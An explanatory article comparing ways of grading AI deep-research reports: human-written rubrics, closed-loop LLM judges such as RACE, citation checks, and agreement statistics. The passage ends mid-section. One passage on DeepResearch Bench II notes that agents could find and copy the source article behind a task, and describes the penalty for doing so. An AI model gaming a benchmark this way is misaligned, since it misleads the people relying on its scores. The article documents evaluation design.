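# Grading AI-written research reports: human-written rubrics, closed-loop LLM judges and citation checks compared

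## What is a research-report benchmark, and who does the grading?

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches many sources over many steps and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one. A research-report benchmark is a fixed set of questions for such agents and a procedure for scoring their reports. Writing the questions is laborious but fairly well understood. Benchmarks differ mainly in how they score the reports.

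*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's work as a loop in which it splits the question into smaller queries, gathers material from the web and other tools, keeps track of what it has found, and writes an answer with its sources attached. A single report may draw on hundreds of live web sources, according to *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025). The reports are long. When Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 101 prompts to three commercial agents for *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Google's Gemini averaged about 7,500 words a report, OpenAI's ChatGPT about 6,300 and Perplexity about 1,800.

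Tests of simpler search agents use questions with one short answer, so a program can score the responses against an answer key. This doesn't work for reports because, as Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *DREAM*, two experts given the same query will write different reports, which may be equally good.

*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much professional reports differ. The researchers collected 3,079 Chinese financial research reports, sorted them into 99 types (such as studies of oil and gas producers) and used language models to identify the analytical questions that recur within each type. For the median type, an average professional report covered only 54% of these questions. Some of that gap must come from the subject matter, since the reports in a type deal with different companies. Still, a benchmark that used one such report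 as its answer key would leave out nearly half of what other professionals thought worth analysing. It would also produce different results. When the researchers counted only the questions that each task's own source report supported, agents' scores rose by 10.5 points and the order of the ten agents changed.

One solution is to avoid grading the report itself. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) calls the assessment of a detailed report "inherently subjective" and instead scores a list of claims, based on how many of them are correct and how many of all the correct claims the list includes. This works for a task like finding every paper that uses certain datasets. But it leaves out the explanation and argument, which are why most people would want a report, so most benchmarks grade the whole text and need criteria for doing so.

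### One task and the terms for grading it

In an example query from Ben Avraham and colleagues, a user asks for a compliance update on TikTok's legal status in the United States, and in particular how close the deadline is for ByteDance, its Chinese owner, to divest the American business. When they ran the query in December 2025, the deadline was January 23, 2026. President Trump had extended it several times from the original date of January 19, 2025.

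A *criterion* is one checkable statement about what a report should or should not contain. "The report identifies the law that requires the divestiture" is a criterion for this task, and so is "the report gives the deadline as January 23, 2026". A *rubric* is the full set of criteria for one task, usually with weights. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the deadline, 3 for the law, and 2 for an analysis of whether a sale is practicable. A report that gets the deadline and the law right but skips the analysis scores 8 out of 10.

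An *LLM judge* is a language model that reads the report, applies the criteria and returns verdicts or scores. Some benchmarks also give the judge a *reference report*, a second report on the same task to score the first against. The reference can be AI-written. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes its references from Google's deep research agent.

A *claim–source pair* is one statement from a report together with one source the report cites for it. For example, the TikTok report might say the deadline is January 19, 2025, and link to a 2024 news article that gives that date. The pair passes on *citation support* because the article backs the claim. But by December 2025 the claim is out of date, so it fails on *factual correctness*, which is whether the claim is true, regardless of its source.

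### Writing the criteria and applying them

One party often writes the grading criteria and another applies them. People write the criteria in a "human-written rubric", but the grader may not be human.

ResearchRubrics is the clearest case. People wrote all 2,593 of its criteria, and Sharma and colleagues stress that no language model drafted any of them. But a language model does the grading, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Nine human annotators graded 303 reports only to test how far the judges could be trusted, so a new system can get its score without any person reading its reports. The benchmark still counts as human-curated because people decided what a good report must contain. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in the same way, with a panel of experts who wrote 101 fixed rubric items and an LLM judge that applies them.

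The judge can also change while the rest of the benchmark stays the same. Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge report quality in the original DeepResearch Bench. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) gives a score on the same benchmark with GPT-5.5 as the judge, but with the official prompt, reference reports, weights and scoring code. Two scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from different judges, and readers can only tell if the developers name the judge.

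Ben Avraham and colleagues sort existing benchmarks into three groups by how their grading criteria are created and applied. In the first, people define the criteria. In the second, the *closed loop*, a language model writes and applies the criteria. The third is the *citation workflow*, a fixed pipeline that extracts claim–source pairs, fetches each cited page and has a language model decide whether the page supports the claim. It needs no task-specific criteria because it applies the same test to every pair.

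Their comparison covers five benchmarks: ResearchRubrics, DeepResearch Bench, LiveResearchBench, DeepResearch Arena (Wan and colleagues, 2025) and DeepResearchGym (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025). DeepResearchGym takes real search queries and checks whether a report covers the key points of the pages that users clicked on.

| Benchmark | Authors | Who creates the task's criteria | Who applies them | Check on sources |
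|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | Sharma and colleagues | People | LLM judge | Same rubric, same judge |
| LiveResearchBench | Wang and colleagues | A model drafts, people verify | LLM judge | LLM judge and citation workflow |
| DeepResearchGym | Ning and colleagues | A model, from pages that people clicked | LLM judge | Citation workflow |
| DeepResearch Bench | Du and colleagues | A model | LLM judge | Citation workflow |
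| DeepResearch Arena | Wan and colleagues | A model | LLM judge | Citation workflow |

The fourth column is the same all the way down. Four of the five also combine methods, so it is safer to classify a benchmark's individual metrics than the benchmark as a whole. (For a few metrics, such as clarity in DeepResearchGym, nobody writes criteria task by task. The judge gets the same general instructions every time.)

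Researchers disagree about which benchmarks belong in the first group. Ben Avraham and colleagues count the top three rows as human-defined. Sharma and colleagues deny that LiveResearchBench and DeepResearchGym have human-authored rubrics, and they worry that a person who only reviews a model's draft will anchor on it. The stricter reading seems better for comparing human and model authorship, because a reviewer can easily strike out a bad criterion but is less likely to notice one that the model left out.

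### Four qualities of a report

Benchmarks use different names for what they measure, and *DREAM* reduces these to four qualities.

- **Presentation quality** is how well the report communicates: clear sentences, sensible headings, a structure that a reader can follow. A grader could assess this in the TikTok report while knowing nothing about the law.
- **Task compliance** is whether the report does what the user asked, including what the user would expect without spelling it out. The TikTok report has to say how near the deadline is, and should probably mention the lawsuits too.
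- **Analytical depth** is the quality of the reasoning. A deep report would work out whether a sale is feasible at all, given the difficulty of separating TikTok's recommendation algorithm and the need for Chinese approval.
- **Source quality** covers both citation support and factual correctness.

To produce the four qualities, Ben Avraham and colleagues had language-model agents extract 48 criteria from the documentation and code of four benchmarks. A single model then grouped the criteria by meaning, with each group required to draw on more than one benchmark. The four qualities therefore summarise what benchmark builders were already measuring, and probably leave out anything that all the builders neglected or only one of them thought of. Han and colleagues started from 80 existing standards for reports across 20 fields, and had experts consolidate them into seven dimensions and 25 subdimensions.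 The shorter list is coarser, but it fits the benchmarks in the table. It also makes it easy to see that a citation workflow, unlike the other methods, assesses only citation support, which is one part of source quality.

### Measuring whether two graders agree

There is no answer key to check an LLM judge against, so researchers use several measures to compare its judgments with people's.

The simplest measure of agreement between a judge and a person is the share of verdicts on which they match, but it can mislead. Suppose a person marks eight of ten criteria as met and two as unmet. Judge A marks all ten as met. Judge B correctly marks seven of the eight met criteria and one of the two unmet ones. Each judge agrees with the person on eight of the ten verdicts, even though Judge A missed both unmet criteria.

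*Macro F1* exposes this by scoring each kind of verdict separately. For "met", precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the person shares, and recall is the share of the person's "met" verdicts that the judge also gave. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Judge A has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1 on "met", which gives an F1 of 0.89. Its F1 on "unmet" is 0. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each verdict, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. Judge A's macro F1 is 0.44. Judge B has an F1 of 0.875 on "met" and 0.5 on "unmet", for a macro F1 of 0.69. Sharma and colleagues use macro F1 to compare judges with human annotators, and their three judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76 when the only options were "met" and "unmet".

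*Cohen's kappa* makes a different correction and subtracts the agreement that would arise by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both graders assigned their verdicts at random but in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Judge A always answers "met" and the person does so 80% of the time, so $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.8 and kappa is 0. For Judge B, $p_e$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

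| | Raw agreement | Macro F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A (marks everything as met) | 80% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Judge B (one mistake of each kind) | 80% | 0.69 | 0.38 |

The correction makes a visible difference in practice. The first author of *RubricAtlas*, a finance graduate student, marked 300 verdicts without seeing the judges' answers and agreed with one LLM judge on 74.3% of them. Kappa was 0.49. (Working backwards, luck alone would have produced agreement of about 50%.)

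Other measures compare whole reports. One is *pairwise agreement*, the share of report pairs for which the judge and a person prefer the same report. If a person ranks four reports W, X, Y, Z and a judge ranks them W, Y, X, Z, they disagree on only one of the six pairs, X and Y, so pairwise agreement is 5/6, or about 83%. Choosing at random would give about 50%.

*Rank correlation* expresses the same kind of comparison on a scale from −1, for a complete reversal, to 1, for identical order. Kendall's tau subtracts the number of pairs in opposite order from the number in the same order and divides by the total, which here gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's correlation uses how far each item moved and gives 0.8 for the same two rankings, so tau and Spearman values are not interchangeable. The two LLM judges in *RubricAtlas* ranked ten agents with a tau of 0.87. Ten agents make 45 pairs, so if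 there were no ties, the judges disagreed about three of them. When the researchers used only the criteria from a single source report, tau against the full ranking was 0.60, which means about nine of the 45 pairs were in opposite order.

A model can agree with humans far more closely on the average quality of systems than on individual reports. Du and colleagues asked a model to score reports using a bare prompt without tailored criteria. Its average scores for four agents correlated almost perfectly with the human averages (0.99 on Pearson's measure of how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line). Yet it agreed with the human experts on only 58.89% of individual pairs of reports. Errors on single reports largely cancel out over 50 tasks, and four agents of quite different strength are not hard to rank.

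Human experts do not agree perfectly with each other, so a grading method should not be expected to agree perfectly with them. Du and colleagues had three experts score each report, and the experts agreed with one another on 68.44% of pairs. The team's closed-loop method, RACE, agreed with the experts on 71.33%, which looks about as good as the task allows given the human figure.

This comparison doesn't establish that the judge is better than an expert, because the human preference in it is an average over three people, which is steadier than any one person's view and so easier to match. On 13 of the 50 tasks, the experts' scores for the same report varied more than scores varied between reports, and Du and colleagues left those tasks out of their task-by-task correlations. Agreement also doesn't show that the grades are right, since two graders can miss the same error. Han and colleagues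 point out that graders without domain expertise, human or machine, can miss errors that a specialist would catch.

Human scores are scarce, so researchers reuse them. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tests other LLM judges against the human annotations for 200 reports from DeepResearch Bench. Any noise in the original experts' scores carries over into the new test.

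## How does grading against human-written rubrics work?

ResearchRubrics is the best example of this method on its own, because Sharma and colleagues, many of them at the data company Scale AI, used no language models to write the criteria. Developers still use the benchmark. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, from September 2026, gives scores on it for four agents.

### Writing the rubric

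The team took ideas for its 101 prompts from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions. The subjects include machine learning, history, consumer purchases and creative writing.

Three people work on each task. One drafts the prompt and the criteria, and another reviews the draft. The two revise it until the reviewer approves. A third then reviews the result independently and makes any last changes. In an illustration of the process, the task is to decide whether social media has done more good or harm. An early criterion gives 1 point if the response talks about different things, like politics. The final version is much easier to apply consistently. It gives 5 points for covering at least five areas of society, and it lists examples such as mental health and the economy.

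Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, meaning people with a strong STEM background who are skilled at designing and evaluating tasks. Everyone worked only in domains they knew, but the team did not recruit a specialist for each prompt. This hardly matters for a prompt about finding an apartment within a budget, but it might for the 13 prompts on historical analysis. A well-read engineer knows that a report on the causes of a war should discuss alliances, but may not know which explanations historians have abandoned.

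A finished rubric has 20 to 43 criteria, with an average of about 26. The largest group, at 39%, covers implicit requirements, which are points a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Another 28% covers explicit requests. The rest cover synthesis across sources, clarity, following instructions, and references. Only 3.5% of the criteria cover references, an average of less than one per task, so a report's citations usually have little effect on its score.

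Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. A criterion is mandatory if its weight is ±4 or ±5, and optional otherwise. Negative weights are for faults. For example, a report loses 4 points under the social media rubric if it makes sweeping statements about mental health without citations.

The judge receives the whole report and one criterion at a time. It is instructed to rely only on what the document contains and to return one of the three verdicts (satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied) with reasons and supporting quotations. It does not look anything up. If the criterion lists examples of correct answers, the judge can compare the report with them. Otherwise it can use only its own knowledge.

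### From verdicts to a score

The score for a task adds up the weights of the criteria that the report satisfies and divides by the total of the positive weights:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the report satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it partially does and 0 if it does not. For a negative criterion, "satisfied" means the report has the fault it describes.

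Suppose a rubric has four criteria. The report meets one worth +5, partly meets one worth +4, misses one worth +3 and commits a fault worth −4. Its score is

$$S = \frac{5 + 2 + 0 - 4}{5 + 4 + 3} = \frac{3}{12} = 0.25$$

Without the fault, it would score 7/12, or 0.58.

Sharma and colleagues also report a two-way version, which treats "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". The same report then gets (5 − 4)/12, or 0.08. It is stricter about merits, but if the team applied the rule to every criterion, it is more lenient about faults, because a partly committed fault deducts nothing instead of half its weight.

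The formula also has no minimum requirement, so failing a "mandatory" criterion only lowers the score. A report that misses the +5 criterion, meets the +4 and +3 criteria and avoids the fault scores 7/12 as well. The benchmark defines a response that fails a criterion of that weight as fundamentally flawed, yet this report gets the same score as one that fully meets the +5 criterion and falls short elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or a lack of polish. Telling which requires checking the mandatory criteria separately.

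### Do the judges agree with people?

Sharma and colleagues compared their nine annotators' verdicts with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreement, measured by macro F1, was 0.72–0.76 with two verdicts and fell to 0.53–0.57 when partial credit was added as a third. The team concludes that partial credit makes grading more ambiguous without making it better at distinguishing between reports.

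Some of that gap is arithmetic, because a person who gives "partially satisfied" and a judge that gives "not satisfied" disagree under three-way grading but agree under two-way grading. The score expected by chance also differs. A grader who guesses at random, but uses each verdict as often as the person does, gets a macro F1 of about 0.5 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three. The judges averaged 0.73 with two verdicts and 0.55 with three, so they beat chance by similar margins (0.23 and 0.21). But there is more room above chance with three verdicts, so the judges covered 46% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement with two verdicts and only 32% with three. The middle verdict does seem harder to apply, but the raw drop of 18.5 points exaggerates how much harder.

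Judges and annotators disagreed slightly more often about references and synthesis, relative to the number of criteria. They disagreed less about mandatory criteria, which is reassuring because those affect the score most.

### What happened when a model rewrote the criteria

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether the wording of the criteria affects agreement. Their original criteria often include short examples in brackets. In one condition, a model deleted only the examples. In another, a model rewrote each criterion as a single sentence of about 100 words, with definitions, boundary conditions and more examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro was presumably the judge, because the agreement scores for the original criteria match its agreement scores in the main study.

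| Reports from | Verdicts | Examples deleted | Original criteria | Rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Two | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | Two | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | Two | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |
| Perplexity | Three | 0.523 | 0.559 | 0.371 |
| Gemini | Three | 0.539 | 0.567 | 0.417 |
| OpenAI | Three | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.387 |

Short examples raised macro F1 by 1 to 4 points, but rewriting the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points. When there were two possible verdicts, agreement under the rewritten criteria was 0.51–0.56, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

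This is a surprisingly large fall for the same judge on the same reports. The most likely explanation is that the rewritten criteria had different requirements. The model was instructed to preserve the original meaning, but also to add any information that might be missing. It could easily expand the criterion from the TikTok example, "the report identifies the law that requires the divestiture", to also require the law's date, its main provisions and the penalties for breaking it. A report that only names the law would pass the original criterion but fail the new version.

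Sharma and colleagues do not report that the annotators graded again with the rewritten criteria. If they didn't, the experiment compares human grades on the original criteria with the judge's grades on the rewritten ones, and low agreement would be likely even if the rewritten criteria were good.

The experiment is decent evidence that models shouldn't expand criteria unsupervised and that a longer criterion isn't necessarily clearer. Sharma and colleagues conclude that automated expansion cannot replace expert curation, which seems fair for this kind of expansion. But the experiment provides little evidence about model-written criteria in general, because no model wrote a rubric from scratch and nobody compared a model's short criteria with a person's. Agreement is also not enough to make a criterion useful, since people and judges could agree perfectly on something trivial, such as whether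 a report has a title.

One training result favors model-written rubrics instead. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), researchers trained a model to write a rubric for each query and used those rubrics to reward a research agent. The agent then did better on DeepResearch Bench than versions trained with general human-written rubrics or with rubrics written by GPT-5. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the rubrics either, because the human rubrics were general while the model's were specific to each query, and DeepResearch Bench uses model-written criteria.

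### Should a criterion contain the answer?

In *DeepResearch Bench II*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that ResearchRubrics' criteria are too coarse to catch false information. They illustrate this with a criterion from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, that requires a response to briefly describe common causes of muscle weakness in infants. A judge without knowledge of those causes will pass a response that gives the wrong ones.

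Their solution is to put the answer in the criterion. Instead of checking whether a report "gave reasons for labor loss" in small cities, the judge checks whether it attributes the loss to a mismatch in job structure. The answers come from 132 open-access articles and reports by experts, one for each task, and the team turns them into criteria in four stages:

1. A language model reads the article and writes a task and a set of criteria.
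2. The judge applies the criteria to the article itself. If the article passes fewer than 90% of those on information recall or on analysis, the model starts again. An article ought to satisfy criteria that come from it, so a low score suggests that the model made some of them up.
3. Annotators remove illogical or redundant criteria and fix unclear wording.
4. Specialists in the field check the criteria against the article, drop inessential ones and look for important omissions.

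This produces 9,430 yes/no criteria, or about 71 per task. The criteria are unweighted, and the score is the share that the report passes. Since the source articles are on the open web, an agent could find the one behind its task and copy from it. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, the official countermeasure is to give the report −1 on a criterion if the sentence that would satisfy it cites the blocked source article.

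The objection to ResearchRubrics is right in principle but probably overstated. Many of its criteria include examples of correct answers, but agreement fell only slightly when the team deleted the examples. This result isn't decisive, because an annotator who doesn't know the subject may miss the same errors as the judge.

When the criterion contains the answer, a report that attributes the labour loss to something else fails, even with good evidence. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing articles from reputable journals and institutions, but even a good article reflects its author's choices about what to cover. Wang and colleagues address this in *RubricAtlas* by pooling requirements from many expert reports of the same type. They leave the validity of a report's arguments out of the combined score because the general rules they tested for judging it need more validation.

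### A fixed scheme with expert guidance

DEER provides better evidence that judges need subject knowledge. Its 101 rubric items are the same for every report, so an agent's weaknesses are easy to compare across tasks, but no item can cover the facts of a particular subject. Han and colleagues therefore add guidance for each of their 50 tasks. They start from questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions with known answers. A specialist with at least a master's degree or equivalent expertise turns each question into a report prompt and lists what an adequate report should cover as checkable statements. Another specialist in the field reviews the list. The judge sees the guidance with the rubric and scores each item from 1 to 10.

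The team tested these components by adding them one at a time. Specialists gave each of 45 reports two ratings, and five LLM judges scored the same reports. The table gives averages over the judges. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the judges agree with one another and, like kappa, corrects for chance.

| What the judge receives | Spearman correlation with people | Pairwise agreement with people | Krippendorff's alpha between judges |
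|---|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall score | 0.59 | 68% | 0.46 |
| Also the broad dimensions | 0.62 | 77% | 0.32 |
| Also the detailed rubric | 0.59 | 76% | 0.33 |
| Also the expert guidance | 0.71 | 84% | 0.55 |

Breaking the dimensions down into detailed items did not improve the judges' agreement with people, and the small declines were well within the spread between judges. Adding the guidance improved every measure and made the judges more consistent with one another. With only 45 reports, the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that people contribute most through their knowledge of the particular task, and that a long list of general standards helps much less.

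### Real queries and specialist authors

Specialists wrote the rubrics for *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity. The tasks come from requests that users made to Perplexity's agent in September and October 2025, and the researchers deliberately sampled ones where the user was unhappy with the result. A language model removed personal details and then made the requests more demanding. For example, a question about the pay of Google's chief executive might become a comparison of Google, Meta and Apple. After filtering, the researchers kept 100 tasks.

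Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, developed the rubrics. For each task, one specialist drafted the rubric over at least six rounds of exchange with a language model, and another reviewed it. The researchers then ran Perplexity's agent on the task. If it scored above 90%, they took this as a sign that the task was too easy or the rubric too lenient, and sent the task back to the first specialist. About 45% of tasks went back.

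This test keeps the benchmark difficult, but it tunes the difficulty to one product, which if anything should put Perplexity's agent at a disadvantage. A DRACO score is also a poor guide to how well an agent handles ordinary requests, because the researchers selected for failure both when they sampled the queries and when they revised the rubrics.

DRACO has about 39 criteria per task, half of them on factual accuracy, and the judge answers yes or no to each. The score works much as in ResearchRubrics, except that it cannot fall below zero and the penalties can be far larger. A positive criterion is worth at most 20 points, while a dangerous medical recommendation can lose a report 500, so offsetting it would take 25 criteria of the highest weight. In ResearchRubrics, a single criterion worth +5 cancels out the worst possible fault. DRACO's approach seems better for medicine, where one dangerous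 recommendation makes even a thorough report bad.

### The trouble with checking a draft

In LiveResearchBench, specialists write the queries, but people work on the checklists only after GPT-5 has drafted one for each query. One query asks for the size and growth of the American market for enterprise AI services in 2024–2025. Its nine checklist items include whether the report gives the market size for both years and whether it focuses on the United States. Annotators label every item as appropriate, not appropriate, valid but not necessary, or in need of modification. A second group reviews the labels, and a third resolves conflicts and finalises the list.

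These checklist items are easy to apply. Wang and colleagues report 100% agreement between their LLM judges and people on coverage, compared with less than 50% when a judge gave a score from 1 to 5. But the items are easy partly because they check only whether a report covers a topic, so a report with the wrong market size still passes the item on market size.

The five benchmarks put people at different points in the process:

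| Benchmark | First draft of the criteria | What people do next | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | A person | Two others review and revise | One of three verdicts |
| DEER | An expert panel, plus a specialist's guidance for each task | Other experts review | Score from 1 to 10 |
| DRACO | A specialist working with a model | Other experts review | Yes or no |
| DeepResearch Bench II | A model, from an expert's article | Annotators and specialists revise | Yes or no |
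| LiveResearchBench | A model, from the query | Three groups check and correct | Yes or no |

Sharma and colleagues object to starting from a model's draft mainly because of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first, which makes gaps in the draft easy to miss. LiveResearchBench's labels may make this worse, because all four apply only to items already on the list. The last group can still refine the checklist, but the procedure doesn't prompt anyone to look for gaps.

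Li and colleagues make the same objection to LiveResearchBench, although a model also writes the first draft of their own criteria. The objection applies less to their criteria because the model works from an expert's article and their specialists are explicitly told to look for omissions. However, the model still makes the initial choice of which parts of the article become criteria.

People anchor on each other's drafts too, and two of the three people who work on a ResearchRubrics task are reviewing somebody else's rubric. But human and model first drafts are likely to leave out different things. A model drafting a rubric may overlook the same aspects of a question as a similar model writing the report, and the rubric will then not penalise the omission. A person is less likely to share the blind spots of the agent under test. This seems to me the strongest reason to prefer a human first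 draft, but it is an argument rather than a finding. Sharma and colleagues did not measure anchoring, which would require one group to write rubrics from scratch while another edited a model's drafts for the same tasks.

The argument for having experts check model-drafted rubrics is that writing them by hand takes too long to scale. Li and colleagues obtained more than three times as many criteria as ResearchRubrics, with a reported 400 hours of expert review against 2,800 hours of human labour. Perplexity's researchers also point out that what people ask of research agents will change, and they designed their pipeline so that models can keep producing new tasks, with people as a final check. A benchmark that takes thousands of hours to write is hard to replace when its questions become outdated. Reviewers could combine some of the benefits of both approaches by writing down the few things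 they would most want from a report before they read the model's draft rubric.

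## How does a closed loop work, and are model-written criteria as good as human ones?

In a closed loop, a model both writes the grading criteria and applies them, so a benchmark can cover new questions without anyone drafting or reviewing a rubric. DeepResearch Bench scores report quality with a closed-loop method called RACE. Du and colleagues had experienced specialists propose the benchmark's 100 tasks but left the criteria and scoring to a model.

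### From a task to a score

RACE has five steps:

1. A model strips the citations from the report, because long or complicated citation formats can throw off the judge.
2. The judge reads the task and divides a total weight of 1 among four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. It does this several times, and RACE averages the results.
3. For each dimension, the judge writes criteria specific to the task, each with a short explanation and a weight. The weights within a dimension add up to 1.
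4. The judge reads the report next to a reference report on the same task and gives both a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion.
5. RACE works out a weighted average for each report and compares the two.

One example in the prompts concerns the effect of remote work on commercial property in large American cities. Its criteria for comprehensiveness include coverage of remote-work trends (weight 0.15), of the effects on offices, shops and industrial buildings (0.20), and of differences between cities (0.15). The criteria list topics to cover but no answers, such as the actual vacancy rate in San Francisco. The scoring prompt contains only the task, the criteria and the two reports, so a report with invented vacancy rates could score well if the numbers look plausible.

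The reference report is the closest thing to outside evidence, since Google's agent searched the web to write it. But the RACE judge grades the reference on the same criteria as the other report, rather than using it as an answer key.

In symbols, the weighted average for a report $R$ is

$$S_{\text{int}}(R) = \sum_d W_d \sum_k w_{d,k}\, s_{d,k}(R)$$

where $W_d$ is the weight of dimension $d$, $w_{d,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ within it, and $s_{d,k}(R)$ is the report's score on that criterion. The final score is the report's share of the two averages:

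$$S_{\text{final}} = \frac{S_{\text{int}}(\text{target})}{S_{\text{int}}(\text{target}) + S_{\text{int}}(\text{reference})}$$

Another example in the prompts, for a task about investing in suburban charging stations for electric cars, sets the weights at 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.35 for insight, 0.20 for instruction following and 0.15 for readability. Suppose a report averages 8.0, 7.6, 8.2 and 8.0 on these dimensions, for a weighted average of 2.40 + 2.66 + 1.64 + 1.20 = 7.9. If the reference gets 8.0, the final score is 7.9/(7.9 + 8.0) = 0.497, which the leaderboard would show as 49.7.

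### Why the scores bunch near 50

A score of 49.7 looks like a fail, but it means that the report is almost as good as the reference. The formula also squeezes large differences in quality into a narrow range. If the reference gets 8.0, the possible results look like this:

| Report's average out of 10 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 33.3 | 42.9 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 52.9 | 55.6 |

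A perfect report gets only 55.6, though it could score higher in practice because the judge scores the reference anew each time and may mark it down next to a better report. Near the middle, a change of one point out of ten moves the final score by only about three points.

In the original results, Google's agent scored 48.9, OpenAI's 47.0, Perplexity's 42.3 and Grok's 40.2. If the references averaged 8.0, these scores correspond to about 7.6, 7.1, 5.9 and 5.4 out of ten. Google's two-point lead over OpenAI would then be about half a point on the judge's own scale, and its lead over Grok more than two points. Du and colleagues acknowledge the compression and advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences instead of absolute scores.

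The compression gets worse as agents improve. Going from 6 to 8 out of ten adds 7.1 points to the final score, but going from 8 to 10 adds only 5.6. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, the benchmark's references in September 2026 were still the ones Google's agent wrote in April 2025. The official criteria had not changed either, so GPT-5.5 was apparently applying criteria written by an older model.

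### Does RACE agree with experts?

Du and colleagues compared RACE with human annotators on 50 Chinese-language tasks, using reports from four agents. They recruited more than 70 annotators with master's degrees and relevant expertise, and each worked on at most three tasks.

RACE agreed with the experts slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (68.4% of pairs), but the experts may have been rushing. They spent an average of an hour and a half on the four reports for a task, or about 22 minutes per report, while Du and colleagues estimate that a thorough review takes 30 to 60 minutes. Rushing would lower the experts' agreement with one another, making it easier for RACE to exceed.

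RACE's overall correlation of 99.5% with the experts is weak evidence of how well it judges reports because, like the 98.9% for a plain prompt without criteria, it is based on the average scores of only four agents. Suppose people give four agents averages of 5.0, 5.2, 7.0 and 7.2, and a judge gives them 5.2, 5.0, 7.2 and 7.0. The judge ranks both the weaker pair and the stronger pair in the wrong order, but the correlation is still 0.98 because the gap between the pairs is much larger than the differences within them. RACE's scores also split the agents in the study into two strong ones and two weaker ones. The highest correlation, 99.7%, came from a version of RACE without any weights.

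Pairwise agreement is more informative. Du and colleagues removed or changed parts of RACE to see how much each one contributes:

| Version | Pairwise agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.9% |
| RACE without the reference report | 66.6% |
| RACE with fixed criteria for all tasks | 68.3% |
| RACE with the two reports in reverse order | 69.6% |
| RACE without any weights | 71.1% |
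| Full RACE | 71.3% |

Four reports per task make six pairs, so the 50 tasks give 300 pairs, and each percentage point is three pairs. The reference makes the largest improvement, about 14 pairs, while the weights make a difference of less than one pair. Du and colleagues added the reference because their judge tended to give every report a high score when it read them one at a time.

RACE beats the plain prompt by 12.4 points, and 9.4 of those remain when the model writes no criteria for the task. The other 3 points amount to about nine pairs, which could easily be luck in a sample of this size. The fixed criteria are very general, such as whether a report covers the key areas or has original analysis. Yet with these criteria and a reference, the judge agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. The study therefore supports comparing reports side by side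 on a structured list of criteria, but it is weak evidence that the model is good at deciding what belongs on the list.

### A checklist without a reference

*DeepResearch Arena* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses no reference report and also generates its questions automatically. Models extracted research ideas from recordings of more than 200 academic seminars and turned them into over 10,000 tasks. Another model ranked the tasks by comparing them in pairs, and the team tested agents on the top 100.

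To grade a report, a model first reads the task and writes a weighted checklist, with items such as factual correctness, method and clarity of reasoning. A model then scores the report on each item, and the grade is the weighted average of those scores.

Wan and colleagues argue that having one model write the checklist and another apply it reduces bias. However, their experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash for both tasks, so they didn't test this argument.

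Scores on English tasks ranged from 2.21 to 4.03, although Du and colleagues' experience might suggest they would all be high. But the systems were easy to tell apart, since they included ordinary models with a search tool as well as dedicated research agents. The lowest-scoring system wrote about 1,100 tokens per answer (a token is a word or part of a word), and the highest-scoring wrote about 5,600.

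Oddly, Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for third place on English tasks with 2.97 but came first on Chinese tasks with 4.03. This could be a real difference in ability or a quirk of the checklists. Measuring agreement with human judgments would help to decide, but the main results don't include it. The checklist uses no outside evidence, although a separate score uses the pages that a report cites.

### Human and model criteria on the same task

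*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how good the criteria are by keeping the judge fixed and changing only who wrote the rubric. It uses 1,147 pairs of responses for which people's preferences were already known. The pairs cover chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety, but not research reports. The team chose hard pairs, such as ones where the worse response is much longer or looks more polished.

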